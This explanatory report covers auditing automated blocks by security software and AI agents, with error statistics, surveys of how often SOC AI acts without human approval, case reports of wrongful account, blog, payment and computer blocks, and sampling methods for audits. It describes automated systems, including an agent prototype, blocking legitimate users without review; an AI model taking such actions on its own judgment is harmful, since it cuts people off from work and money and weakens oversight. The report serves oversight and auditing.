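# Auditing millions of automated blocking decisions by AI security agents

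## How automated blocks are made and checked

In an automated block, software denies someone access or use without waiting for a person to agree. It may cut a computer off the network, disable an account, decline a payment or remove a post. Payment companies, email providers and social platforms have relied on such blocks for years. AI security agents are newer. They investigate signs of attack or abuse by looking up records and weighing explanations, somewhat as a human analyst would, and can then carry out the block themselves. Many are used in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them.

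Automated blocking is fast, but it can take a laptop offline or refuse a card when the owner did nothing wrong. Security staff call this error a false positive; a plainer name is a wrongful block. Because nobody reviews the case beforehand, someone has to find these errors afterwards, and the way to find them depends on how the block came about.

### One block from start to finish

In August 2026 Microsoft published a timed record of one block by its security product, Defender. An employee at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security operations center, had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from an attacker's server. At 09:23:20 two detection engines raised alerts, one for suspicious commands and the other for a pattern of activity that looked like a real attack. Defender spent the next 102 seconds combining the alerts and selecting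 a response. Malicious code was running on one machine with no sign of spread, so the response was to contain only that machine. By 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alerts, the computer could communicate over the network only with Defender. A QNET analyst then picked up the case.

This block was correct, and a vendor chose it for publication. An administrator's unusual but legitimate script could plausibly trigger the same steps. The computer would then stay isolated until the isolation expired automatically, as Microsoft designs these isolations to do, or until a staff member released it manually from a console. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes that console.

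Most automated blocks follow roughly this chain, whatever they act on. The table sets out typical forms of it in four settings.

| Step | Isolating a computer | Disabling an account | Declining a payment | Removing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Alerts from the machine and network | Sign-ins, mailbox activity | Card, purchase and customer data | Text, images, user reports |
| Judgement | Combined alerts, or an agent's investigation | Combined alerts, or an agent's investigation | Risk score | Classifier score, or a match with known banned material |
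| Threshold | Required confidence in an attack | Required confidence in a takeover | Cut-off score | Cut-off score for each rule |
| Action | Network access ends | Sign-in stops working | Payment fails | Post disappears |
| Notice | Alert to the SOC | Alert to the SOC or message to the user | Reason to the seller, bare refusal to the buyer | Message to the author |
| Appeal | Call to the help desk | Help desk or web form | Complaint to the seller or bank | Appeal form |
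| Reversal | Release | Re-enabled account | Permission for future payments | Restored post |

The settings differ most at the last step. In a company, the security team gets the first notice. Microsoft, for example, tags the incident and puts a yellow banner across its page. The employee may learn of the block only when the connection drops. Disabling an account can also have wider effects than isolating one machine. If a company keeps an account both in its own directory and in Microsoft's cloud, Defender disables it in both.

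A wrongly declined payment is harder to put right. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that the payment company's fraud filter, Radar, uses hundreds of risk factors to score each payment from 0 to 99. By default, Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more, and allows those that score 65 to 74 but labels their risk elevated. A seller who knows that a blocked customer is honest can add the customer to an allow list, which stops Radar from blocking later attempts. But this does not retry the blocked payment, and by then the customer may have bought elsewhere. Similarly, a platform can restore a wrongly removed post, but the post still loses the readers it would have had while it was down.

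### Scores and investigating agents

A fixed scoring model always gives the same inputs the same score, so an auditor can take last month's payments, move the cut-off from 75 to 80, and count the decisions that would have changed. Defender's automatic containment is closer to this kind of system than the word "autonomous" in Microsoft's publicity suggests. It uses a set of trained models, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, and does not conduct an open-ended investigation.

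Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, built a small prototype that shows what an agent adds. In their worked example, a finance employee's account requests access to a database server that it has never used before. The language model GPT-4 proposes three explanations, each with a confidence: someone has stolen the password and is moving through the network (0.74), someone is abusing login tickets to gain higher privileges (0.52), or there is a harmless misconfiguration (0.21). A second component checks each explanation against a map of the company's machines and permissions. The first survives, the second survives on a condition, and the harmless one drops out because the map contains no service or task that would account for the access. A third component then ranks the possible responses by a formula:

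score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Isolating the employee's computer scores 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.599, and disabling the account scores 0.498. The cycle takes about half a second. Plans with a high expected impact on the business go to a human analyst, and the rest can proceed without one.

The example also shows how an agent could wrongly block someone. The formula has no term for the chance that the employee is innocent. The agent considered that possibility only in the previous step, and rejected it because it found no matching record. It would have done the same if the employee had a new duty that nobody had entered in the company's systems. The prototype ran on an invented network of 50 machines, so it is evidence of how an agent works but not of how often one makes mistakes.

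For an auditor, the final score of such an agent is not enough. The auditor needs a trace of what the agent looked up, what it found and which explanations it dropped, and a second run on the same case may take a different path. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a review of AI agents in network and IT operations, treat this trace as one of the agent's main outputs. They describe each level of autonomy as

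$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}}, T_k^{\text{write}}, G_k)$

where the first term is the set of tools with which the agent may read, the second the set with which it may change things, and the third the set of checks that it cannot bypass. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much thinner evidence once agents change live systems. Isolating a computer belongs to the thin part.

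### Measuring the errors

Suppose a system judges 10,000 cases in a day, of which 100 are truly harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful (here 100 of 10,000, or 1%). Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system blocked (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it blocked (99 of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of blocks that were correct (80 of 179, or about 45%). A system that blocks only 1% of legitimate cases can still be wrong in more than half of its blocks, because legitimate cases far outnumber harmful ones.

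People easily confuse these measures, and vendors do not always say which one they mean. Microsoft specifies that the "99%" confidence it requires before automatic containment refers to precision, so about one containment in a hundred may be wrong. That is a demanding standard, but a service making a million blocks a day would still meet it if 10,000 of them were wrong. Precision also does not measure how many attacks the system missed. The figure depends on Microsoft's own classification of containments as right or wrong, which combines expert judgement with the output of machine learning models.

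That sorting is the hard part, because every measure in the table needs ground truth, the correct answer for each case. Cases that a system lets through often reveal it later, as when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent charge. A declined payment is never completed, so there is no outcome to show whether it was honest. The error rates also depend on the threshold for blocking. As Stripe tells its customers, blocking more transactions lets less fraud through but raises the false positive rate, and no threshold improves both.

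Many security teams do not keep these counts. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 security and IT professionals by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. Only 37% said they track the precision of their AI tools, 25% recall and 17% the false positive rate. The most commonly tracked measure was time and cost savings, at 45%. Even the 17% may be counting false alerts that waste an analyst's time rather than wrongful blocks that stop other people's work.

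### Forms of oversight

Organisations can check automated blocks in several ways. With approval before action, a person must approve each block before it takes effect. In a sample audit, reviewers reassess a random sample of past blocks to estimate how many blocks were wrong overall. Appeals rely on the people affected to report wrong blocks. The share of appealed blocks that staff reverse, called the overturn rate, gives some indication of the quality of blocking decisions, although many people never appeal.

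Randomised release supplies the missing ground truth by letting through a small random share of the cases the system would have blocked, so that its operators can see how those cases turn out. Stripe does something similar by altering the reported risk score for a small subset of payments to measure false positive rate and recall. An outside audit gives the records to someone who does not run the system, such as a regulator or an independent researcher.

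A company can limit an agent's authority in advance, for example by letting it isolate office laptops without approval but never servers. Auditors and courts can then hold the company to that rule. Microsoft lets customers exempt particular accounts and devices from automatic containment, but advises against it.

Approval before action fails first as volume grows, though it sounds like the safest of these methods. Reviewing a million blocks a day at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, which is a day's work for some 4,800 reviewers at seven hours each. Two minutes also allows little more than a glance. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), based on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security, puts a thorough investigation of one alert at about 75 minutes on average. At that pace, the same million blocks would need nearly 180,000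 reviewers. Five reviewers could check a random sample of 1,000 blocks in a day at two minutes each.

A million blocks a day is the scale of a large platform or payment network. For a single security operations centre (SOC), the difficulty is delay rather than volume. The median organisation in Kohgadai's survey receives about 100 alerts a day, and if only some of them lead to a block, an analyst could approve each block. But alerts waited 55 minutes on average before anyone picked them up. Kohgadai cites a CrowdStrike estimate that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they enter to another. If approval takes longer than that, waiting for it still protects legitimate users from mistaken blocks, but it also gives an attacker time to reach other machines.

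### How far SOC agents act alone

Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs have AI tools, though only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Letting AI act without approval is much less common, and the surveys are easy to misread.

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* reports that 14% of security professionals let AI close alerts with no human involved. Darktrace, a security vendor, surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries. *Is an AI SOC Safe to Trust?*, a blog post by the vendor Secure.com, wrongly credits the figure to a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, probably because the Alliance republished Darktrace's summary in April.

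Darktrace also asked a different question, about independent remediation, meaning action against a threat. 14% said AI in their SOC can take some such actions alone, 70% require human approval, and 13% let AI only recommend actions. Closing an alert means deciding that nothing needs doing, so a mistake leaves an attacker at work, while a mistaken block affects a legitimate user. A team could therefore sensibly let AI do either one alone and forbid the other.

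Answers also varied by job. 18% of chief information security officers reported AI that acts independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who work with the tools every day. Darktrace suspects that the analysts' view is more realistic.

In Kohgadai's survey, 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions automatically, another 13% also allow medium-risk ones, and none grant full autonomy. These percentages appear to cover only teams that already run AI, which were 40% of the sample. If so, about 17% of all respondents let AI take some action alone, which is close to Darktrace's result. In the same survey, 57% have a person review every verdict before closure, 40% have senior analysts spot-check a sample, and 5% have no formal process.

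Other figures from 2026 measure different things. Kelly's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (2026) reported in November that 39% of respondents to a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI use AI for autonomous investigations, but an investigation need not end in a block. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports that 32% of organisations allow automated remediation without human approval. That figure comes from a survey by the vendor Kai, which concentrated on fixing software vulnerabilities. SecurityInfoWatch reported that all 500 respondents were chief information security officers, the group that gave the highest figure in Darktrace's survey. In Bromiley's survey, 7% of AI users called their deployment fully autonomous but did not say what the AI does.

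Nearly all of these surveys come from companies that sell the tools, and a vendor sponsored the SANS AI survey. The surveys suggest that about one security team in six or seven let AI take some action against threats on its own in 2026, mostly where the risk was low. The share of blocks that AI made on its own may be different, because one large permissive company may produce more blocks than a hundred cautious ones. The share of teams could rise quickly, because in some products customers can turn on automated responses by changing a setting. CrowdStrike, for example, supplies its agent, Charlotte AI, with automated responses switched off, and each customer decides which actions can run without approval.

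## Case reports and surveys of the harm done by wrongful blocks

Companies seldom publish what happened to the people they blocked by mistake. The best-documented cases became public because the person affected had an audience, or because one error affected many people at once. No one named an investigating AI agent as the cause in any of the cases below. They involve fraud detectors, malware classifiers and antivirus updates, so they are good evidence of what a wrongful block does to people and how hard it is to undo, but weak evidence of how agents make mistakes.

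### A disabled Google account

On November 28, 2026, the developer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account on X. According to Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026), Dunnagan was trying to use Antigravity, Google's app for programming with AI agents. The app required an identity check, and Google disabled the account during his attempt. In its notice, Google alleged that a bot had created the account or used it alongside many others, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). A disabled account may become eligible for deletion after a year.

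Millions of people saw the post. Many developers concluded that a mistake with Google's AI tools could make them lose their email, photos and ability to reset passwords for everything else they use. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind publicly promised a fix, and Google restored the account within a day. On November 30 the company said its automated defences against hijacking and abuse had suspended the account by mistake, and that the suspension was unrelated to AI use.

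IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) includes Dunnagan's own explanation. He activated a gift trial on an account that had been inactive for some time, and the combination seems to have set off fraud detection. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed only that automated security signals were responsible. If Dunnagan is right, there was some reason for suspicion, since a dormant account that suddenly redeems a gift could well have been stolen. But in the notice, Google accused the owner of running a bot, and disputing that requires different evidence from the proof of identity needed to recover a stolen account.

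Publicity got the case to a person who could fix it. Sharma points out that most people in the same position have only the appeal form. Google's wider remedy was to let more users unlock their accounts with a code sent by text message, starting on December 1. Pichai said this would take seconds. It will not work in every case, and InternetUA's *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* (2026) relays the advice to make sure the account has a verified phone number.

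That same weekend another developer, Ed Andersen, described how a block can spread from one service to others. Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone at a Family Mart shop. The freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising service, and removed his channel from YouTube's revenue-sharing programme. Elon Musk and the Epic Games chief executive Tim Sweeney spread the story, and it turned into one about a lost Google account, which Andersen had never claimed. Google did not say that the freeze was an error. Andersen wanted Google to block only the service with the problem.

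### False malware labels on Blogger

A few months earlier Google had made a much larger mistake, and PPC Land's *Blogger owners face 89-day deletion clock as Google malware flags misfire* (2026) has the fullest timeline of it. On the evening of August 4, 2026, owners of sites on Blogger, Google's free blog-hosting service, began to receive emails about a breach of its malware policy. Their dashboards showed a red padlock, a general reference to Blogger's Community Guidelines, a button for requesting a review, and a countdown of 89 days to permanent deletion. Neither the email nor the dashboard identified the offending page or what the system had found on it. Some owners checked Search Console and Safe Browsing, two other Google services that flag malware, and found no warnings.

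Two of the locked blogs were 12 and 18 years old. Their owners noticed that Google had locked active blogs but not inactive ones in the same accounts, though Google has not confirmed such a pattern.

Blogs began to reappear the next day. "Yesterday was removal. Today is reinstatement. No appeal sent," one owner wrote. Another had requested reviews and seen nothing change. Google was evidently correcting the error in bulk rather than reading appeals one by one. SC Media's *Google mistakenly locks hundreds of Blogger websites* mentions users whose blogs came back and then disappeared again. That evening Google blamed a bug that had mislabelled some sites for less than a day. It did not answer PPC Land's question about what review, if any, takes place between an automated malware label and the removal of a blog.

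The blog owners could not know that a correction was coming. TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive* reports that Google warned that blogs could be permanently deleted if nobody appealed. Some people tried to save copies with Google's export tool. One got an archive with images but no posts, and another found that the export of a blog with more than 2,000 articles looked incomplete. An auditor who counted successful appeals would miss every blog that was restored without one.

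### Security tools against their own customers

The same kind of error can take computers offline inside companies. On February 2, 2026, the security company SentinelOne was relying on an outside supplier's ratings of known files, and one rating marked a harmless file as dangerous. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) records alerts across several regions. For some customers, who had set the software to enforce its verdicts, it also cut computers off the network. The company corrected the rating and closed the incident just under four hours after its first notice, but did not publish the number of machines affected. The outage that CrowdStrike caused in 2024 was a different kind of error, because a faulty update crashed the machines and no detector had judged anything harmful.

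A false alarm can look exactly like an attack to the people responding to it. Mechdyne's *Rapid Response to Security Incident*, an IT provider's promotional account, describes one on a New Year's Day. An update to Microsoft's Defender antivirus software had flagged a legitimate file from N-able, which makes remote-management software, and other security products followed Microsoft's lead. On the computers of Mechdyne's clients, SentinelOne's software quarantined the file and blocked all traffic except through one port for remote management. Mechdyne's staff could see that companies around the world had the same problem, but an attack through N-able's software could have caused that too. They kept the machines offline until N-able confirmed that the file was genuine.

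Several products agreed that the file was dangerous, but they were repeating one mistake. An AI agent that looks up a file's reputation during an investigation could repeat such a mistake too, and might even treat the products' agreement as strong evidence.

Correcting the detector does not always repair the damage. On May 20, 2026, Microsoft Defender began to quarantine part of Datto RMM, a program IT providers use to monitor and manage their customers' computers. Kaseya's *Datto RMM* (2026) reports that a corrected Defender update was available the same day. But Microsoft had no automated way to restore the quarantined files, so someone had to repair the affected devices manually. IT providers would usually have done this remotely with Datto RMM, but Defender had disabled it. On June 29, Defender wrongly quarantined part of a newer version of the program, and Kaseya again had to tell its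 customers to make repairs by hand.

Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo every action of automatic attack disruption, the containment feature in the QNET case. This does not conflict with the statement about antivirus quarantine, which is a separate function. But the claim does not specify who has to do the work of undoing an action or how long it takes.

Mass errors also affect user accounts. In April 2025 Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, locked people out at many organisations. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* traces this to a new component that looked for leaked passwords and wrongly rated legitimate users as high risk. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft blamed errors in its internal logging of sign-in tokens, though customers received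 differing explanations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how its author, who was locked out, found the cause in an audit log. The log, which ordinary employees cannot access, showed that the component was added to the organisation's systems and invalidated the author's existing sign-ins within about a minute.

AI file classifiers also make this kind of error. N-able's *Known Issue* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, SentinelOne's "Static AI" engine flagged genuine parts of a new version of macOS, including the login window, as malware and made some computers unstable.

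### Declined payments

A wrongly declined payment leaves much less evidence than a locked blog. The buyer cannot tell whether the cause was a fraud filter, an expired card or a bank's spending limit, and the seller cannot tell whether the buyer was honest. Surveys of shoppers therefore count the refusals that seemed unjustified to them, while surveys of sellers collect estimates of the sales they think they lost. Anyone who sells fraud-prevention software benefits from a large number in either kind of survey, so it matters who paid for the survey.

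Transaction records can help identify wrongful refusals. If a refused buyer pays with another card a minute later and nobody ever disputes the charge, the refusal was probably wrong. But this method misses buyers who gave up or went to a competitor. To include them, the payment company needs to let through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise refuse.

The value of the lost sale is also a poor measure of the harm. A shopper at home can use another card, while a traveller with one working card may have no way to pay for a room. Andersen's refused snack was worth very little, but he lost two sources of income because the payments account behind the refusal was frozen.

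### Who carries the burden

Filters are more likely to flag some honest users than others. A virtual private network (VPN) sends many customers' traffic through a few internet addresses, so one customer's abuse can get everyone who shares an address blocked. People on mobile and university networks also share addresses. Privacy browsers withhold the cookies and device details that sites use to recognise returning customers. People who use screen readers or other assistive technology may navigate by keyboard alone, which a detector trained on mouse movements could mistake for a script.

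An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in such a group. In an invented example, a service has a million legitimate users, 2% of whom use a VPN. It wrongly blocks 2% of the VPN users and 0.1% of the others.

| | Legitimate users | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a VPN | 980,000 | 980 | 0.1% |
| With a VPN | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,380 | 0.138% |

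VPN users make up 2% of users here but receive 29% of the wrongful blocks, even though the overall rate of wrongful blocks is close to 0.1%. To notice this disparity, an auditor would have to record which blocked users had a VPN. Similar records are harder to collect for people who use privacy browsers or assistive technology, because they may have good reasons not to identify themselves.

The real cases show that exposure can be uneven, though they do not measure it for any of these groups. SentinelOne's error in February took computers offline only for customers that had turned on enforcement. A Microsoft employee, eyalh (2025), notes in *Level up your defense* that organisations in education are especially likely to face attacks on user accounts. Automatic disabling is therefore likely to affect their students and staff more often, rightly or wrongly. The remedies are also uneven, because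 a text-message code does not help a person with no phone number on the account, and few people have Dunnagan's following.

### Ranking the harms

The harm from a wrongful block depends largely on how long it lasts, whether anyone can fully reverse it, and how much else relies on the blocked account or machine. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) describes a relatively minor incident, in which staff and students got repeated false virus warnings and some may have lost the use of their webcams. The more serious cases compare as follows.

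| Block | Duration | Reversal | What else stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers cut off the network, February 2026 | Hours | Corrected file rating | All online work on the machine |
| Datto RMM quarantined, May 2026 | Into the next day or longer | Manual repair | Remote management of the computer |
| Blogger sites locked, August 2026 | About a day in many reports | Bulk correction by Google | Access for readers and owners |
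| Google account disabled, November 2026 | Less than a day, with publicity | Action by Google | Other Google services on the account |

Blocks that harm people who never used the blocked system rank highest. In April 2010 an update from the antivirus company McAfee mistook a vital Windows file for malware and disabled computers at many organisations. eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* reported that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries. Police in Kentucky also had trouble. McAfee later offered to pay customers' reasonable repair expenses, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, but paying for repairs does not make up for a patient's delayed treatment. The Register's *Dodgy Kaspersky update borks THOUSANDS of NHS computers* (2013) reported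 that a Kaspersky update quarantined a Windows networking file and cut off computers in Britain's National Health Service. Frozen benefits and bank accounts also rank near the top, since they can leave a person without money for rent or food.

A count of errors gives every wrongful block the same weight, regardless of the harm it does. Two hypothetical systems might each make 100 wrongful blocks in a month. The first isolates 100 laptops for an hour each, a total of 100 hours. The second isolates 99 laptops for ten minutes each and locks one person's main account for 30 days, a total of 736.5 hours (16.5 + 720). If both made the same number of correct blocks, their precision would be identical. Counting hours is better but still incomplete, because an hour without a laptop matters far more in an operating theatre than on a Sunday.

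The length of a block can also be misleading when nobody complains. In one of eyalh's examples, 44% of the accounts that Defender had disabled after attacks were still disabled two weeks later. Microsoft takes this to mean that nobody needed them any more. That is plausible at a university, where former students leave accounts behind, but some owners may have failed to reach the help desk or given up. The post does not describe any attempt to ask them.

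### The case for blocking first

Waiting for certainty before blocking also does harm. CrowdStrike estimates that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, which leaves little time for review, and an attack can do serious damage soon after that. Microsoft describes an older case in which attackers tried to encrypt an organisation's devices about half an hour after their activity began. Microsoft Defender had already contained the account they were using, and the devices enrolled in Defender escaped encryption. Later that day the attackers tried again with other stolen accounts, and again failed to encrypt those devices. Microsoft was describing its own product's success, but with so little time to act, a defender might not want to wait for an analyst.

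The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is a real attack, $A$ the loss that an immediate block would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of blocking a legitimate user. Blocking first is the cheaper choice on average when

$$pA > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{A+C}$$

If a wrongful isolation costs \$500 in lost work and a spreading attack costs \$500,000, isolating a computer lowers the expected cost whenever the chance of such an attack is above about 0.1%. A system could therefore be worth having even if most of its blocks were wrong.

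But the formula assumes that the harms of wrongful blocks add up. One bad antivirus update can disable every computer in a hospital at once, which does far more damage than the same number of isolations spread over a year. The result also depends on whose losses $C$ includes. A company that isolates its own employee's laptop bears the loss of work itself. When a platform disables a customer's account, the customer bears most of the loss, and a platform that leaves this out of $C$ will block too readily.

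The formula also treats a block as all or nothing. A narrower block that stops the attack equally well lowers $C$ without reducing $A$. Google says its standard approach to breaches of its AI usage rules is to warn the user and then disable only the service concerned. That would not be enough against a hijacker who controls the whole account, so a broad block may still be right in that case, and the owner then has even more need of a quick way to regain access. For the Blogger sites, Google could have warned visitors about suspected malware and let owners keep access to their posts while it checked.

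### How often it happens

Google calls false positives rare but gives no number for accounts or blogs. By August 6, more than 500 people had clicked "I have the same question" on the main Blogger support thread, and outside trackers put the number of sites on the service at nearly 200,000. These figures suggest that Google wrongly locked about one blog in 400. But one person can own several blogs, many owners will never have found the thread, and the number of sites is an estimate. Even an exact count of wrongly locked blogs would not give the precision of Google's malware blocks, because nobody outside the company knows how many blogs it locked correctly that day.

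Reported cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Journalists hear about a wrongful block when it affects many people at once or someone with a following, and complaints to Meta's Oversight Board come only from people who persist. Mass errors are easier to discover, since hundreds of people with the same problem will find each other in a forum. An AI agent that investigates each case separately may also make errors for reasons specific to one person, and the people affected would find no one else with the same problem.

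## Statistical theory of checking blocks by sample

The calculations in a sample audit use only the number of blocks, the number reviewed and the number found wrong, so they are the same for an AI agent as for a fraud filter. Figures below without a source are invented examples.

### Rare attacks and precision

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can produce a large share of false alarms. This problem has been familiar in computer security since 2000, when Axelsson described a small office network in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The network writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million are hostile. A detector that flags every hostile record and only one in 100,000 harmless ones has a precision of about 66%. If it flags a more realistic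 70% of hostile records, precision falls to 58%. If it flags every hostile record but also one in 1,000 harmless ones, precision is around 2%.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

A hypothetical service receives 100 million logins a day, of which 0.1% are hostile. Its filter catches 99% of the hostile logins and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

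| | Logins | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Legitimate | 99,900,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 198,900 |

Precision is 99,000 / 198,900, or just under 50%. Catching the last 1% of hostile logins would barely change it. Cutting the false positive rate to one in 100,000 would raise precision to 99%. This is why Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits a detector's performance.

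Axelsson was writing about alarms that a person reads. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people would stop trusting a detector if half its alarms were false. When blocking is automated, every false alarm becomes a wrongful block, whether or not anyone still trusts the detector.

Axelsson acknowledged that the numbers in the argument were assumptions. In tests, some detectors of the time came close to the required false alarm rate, and others missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still does not clearly understand how low the false alarm rate needs to be.

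Precision also changes with the number of hostile logins, even if the filter stays the same. If that number halves on a quiet day, the filter makes about 49,500 correct blocks and 99,950 wrongful ones, and precision drops to 33%. An auditor who saw only the precision might think the filter was broken.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes old blocking rules that wrongly stopped real users of the software-hosting site, and puts these errors at 0.003–0.004% of total traffic, or 30 to 40 requests per million. Precision can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many requests the rules blocked correctly. In the login example, wrongful blocks are 0.1% of all logins but half of all blocks.

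### Margins of error

Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 randomly chosen blocks out of a million and finds 20 wrong. The best estimate is an error rate of 2%, or 20,000 wrongful blocks. A different 1,000 blocks would probably have given a somewhat different answer. The usual formula for the margin is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share found wrong and $n$ the number reviewed. In this case the margin is 0.87 percentage points, so the range runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, or 11,000 to 29,000 wrongful blocks. This is a 95% confidence interval: if the auditor drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

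The total number of blocks does not appear in the formula. A thousand reviews are about as informative for 100 million blocks as for one million, which makes sampling practical for a large platform. However, because $n$ is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

The formula breaks down when errors are few. With one wrong block in 100, it gives a range from −0.95% to 2.95%, and a negative error rate is impossible. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, recommends Wilson's method instead:

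$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95% Wilson score interval contains every true error rate that a standard test would not reject, given the sample result. For one error in a sample of 100 blocks, the interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

An audit that finds no errors can only put an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random blocks are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* sets this chance equal to 5% and solves for $p$, which gives an upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For more than about 30 cases, this is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 blocks without an error, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 wrongful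 blocks in a million. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 blocks without an error.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding up such limits exaggerates the risk. If samples of five types of block all contain no errors, the five true rates are unlikely all to be as high as their upper limits, so the sum of the limits is more pessimistic than the 5% risk suggests.

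If a single company's agent isolates 20 computers in a year, its security team can review all 20 and know exactly how many isolations were wrong. But those 20 cases are a small sample for predicting next year's error rate. Twenty correct isolations are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, so the company could not confirm a vendor's claim of 99% precision from its own records. The estimate would also be imprecise if the team found a few errors. In one of NIST's examples, an inspector finds 4 defective items among 20, and the 90% interval for the defect rate runs from 7% to 40%.

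### An audit of a million blocks

Suppose a platform makes a million blocks of three types each day. The example uses the error rates in the third column to test the plan, but the auditor does not know them.

| Type | Blocks a day | True error rate | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up refusals | 950,000 | 1% | 9,500 |
| Payment declines | 49,000 | 10% | 4,900 |
| Account closures | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
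| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.46% | 14,600 |

A simple random sample of 1,000 blocks would contain about 950 sign-up refusals, 49 payment declines and one account closure. On more than a third of days it would contain no closures. The auditor would get a fair estimate of the overall rate, 1.46% plus or minus 0.74 points, but would learn almost nothing about the blocks that do the most harm to the person affected.

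A stratified sample avoids this problem by drawing from each type of block separately. Suppose the auditor reviews 400 blocks of each type and finds errors at exactly the true rates.

| Type | Wrong in 400 | Margin on the rate | Each reviewed block stands for | Estimated wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up refusals | 4 | ±1.0 point | 2,375 blocks | 9,500 ± 9,300 |
| Payment declines | 40 | ±2.9 points | 122.5 blocks | 4,900 ± 1,400 |
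| Account closures | 80 | ±3.0 points | 2.5 blocks | 200 ± 30 |

The margin of error for closures is smaller than the 3.9 points the usual formula gives, because the auditor has reviewed 40% of them and only the other 60% are uncertain.

Multiplying the errors found in each group by the weights in the fourth column recovers the total: 4 × 2,375 + 40 × 122.5 + 80 × 2.5 = 14,600. Without the weights, the sample's error rate of 10.3% (124 errors in 1,200 blocks) would give 103,000 wrongful blocks in a million, about seven times the weighted total. Meta, for example, measures precision separately for each type of violation before adding up its errors, according to its *False Positive Volume*.

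The stratified plan estimates the total less precisely than the simple sample did, with a margin of about 9,400 instead of 7,400, even though it uses 200 more reviews. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the sign-up refusals, where one more or one fewer error in the sample changes the estimated total by 2,375. If the auditor cared only about the total, the best use of 1,200 reviews would be about 1,035 sign-up refusals, 161 declines and 4 closures, which again leaves the closures almost unexamined. A reasonable compromise is to keep 400 declines and 400 closures and review 2,000 sign-up refusals, which reduces the margin on the total to about 4,400. At two minutes a block, the 2,800 reviews would take about 13 people one seven-hour day.

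The plus-or-minus figures are also rough because there were only four errors among the sign-up refusals. Wilson's method gives an error rate for those refusals of between 0.4% and 2.5%, a range that extends further above the estimate than below it. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* (Statistics Canada) extends the method to stratified and weighted samples.

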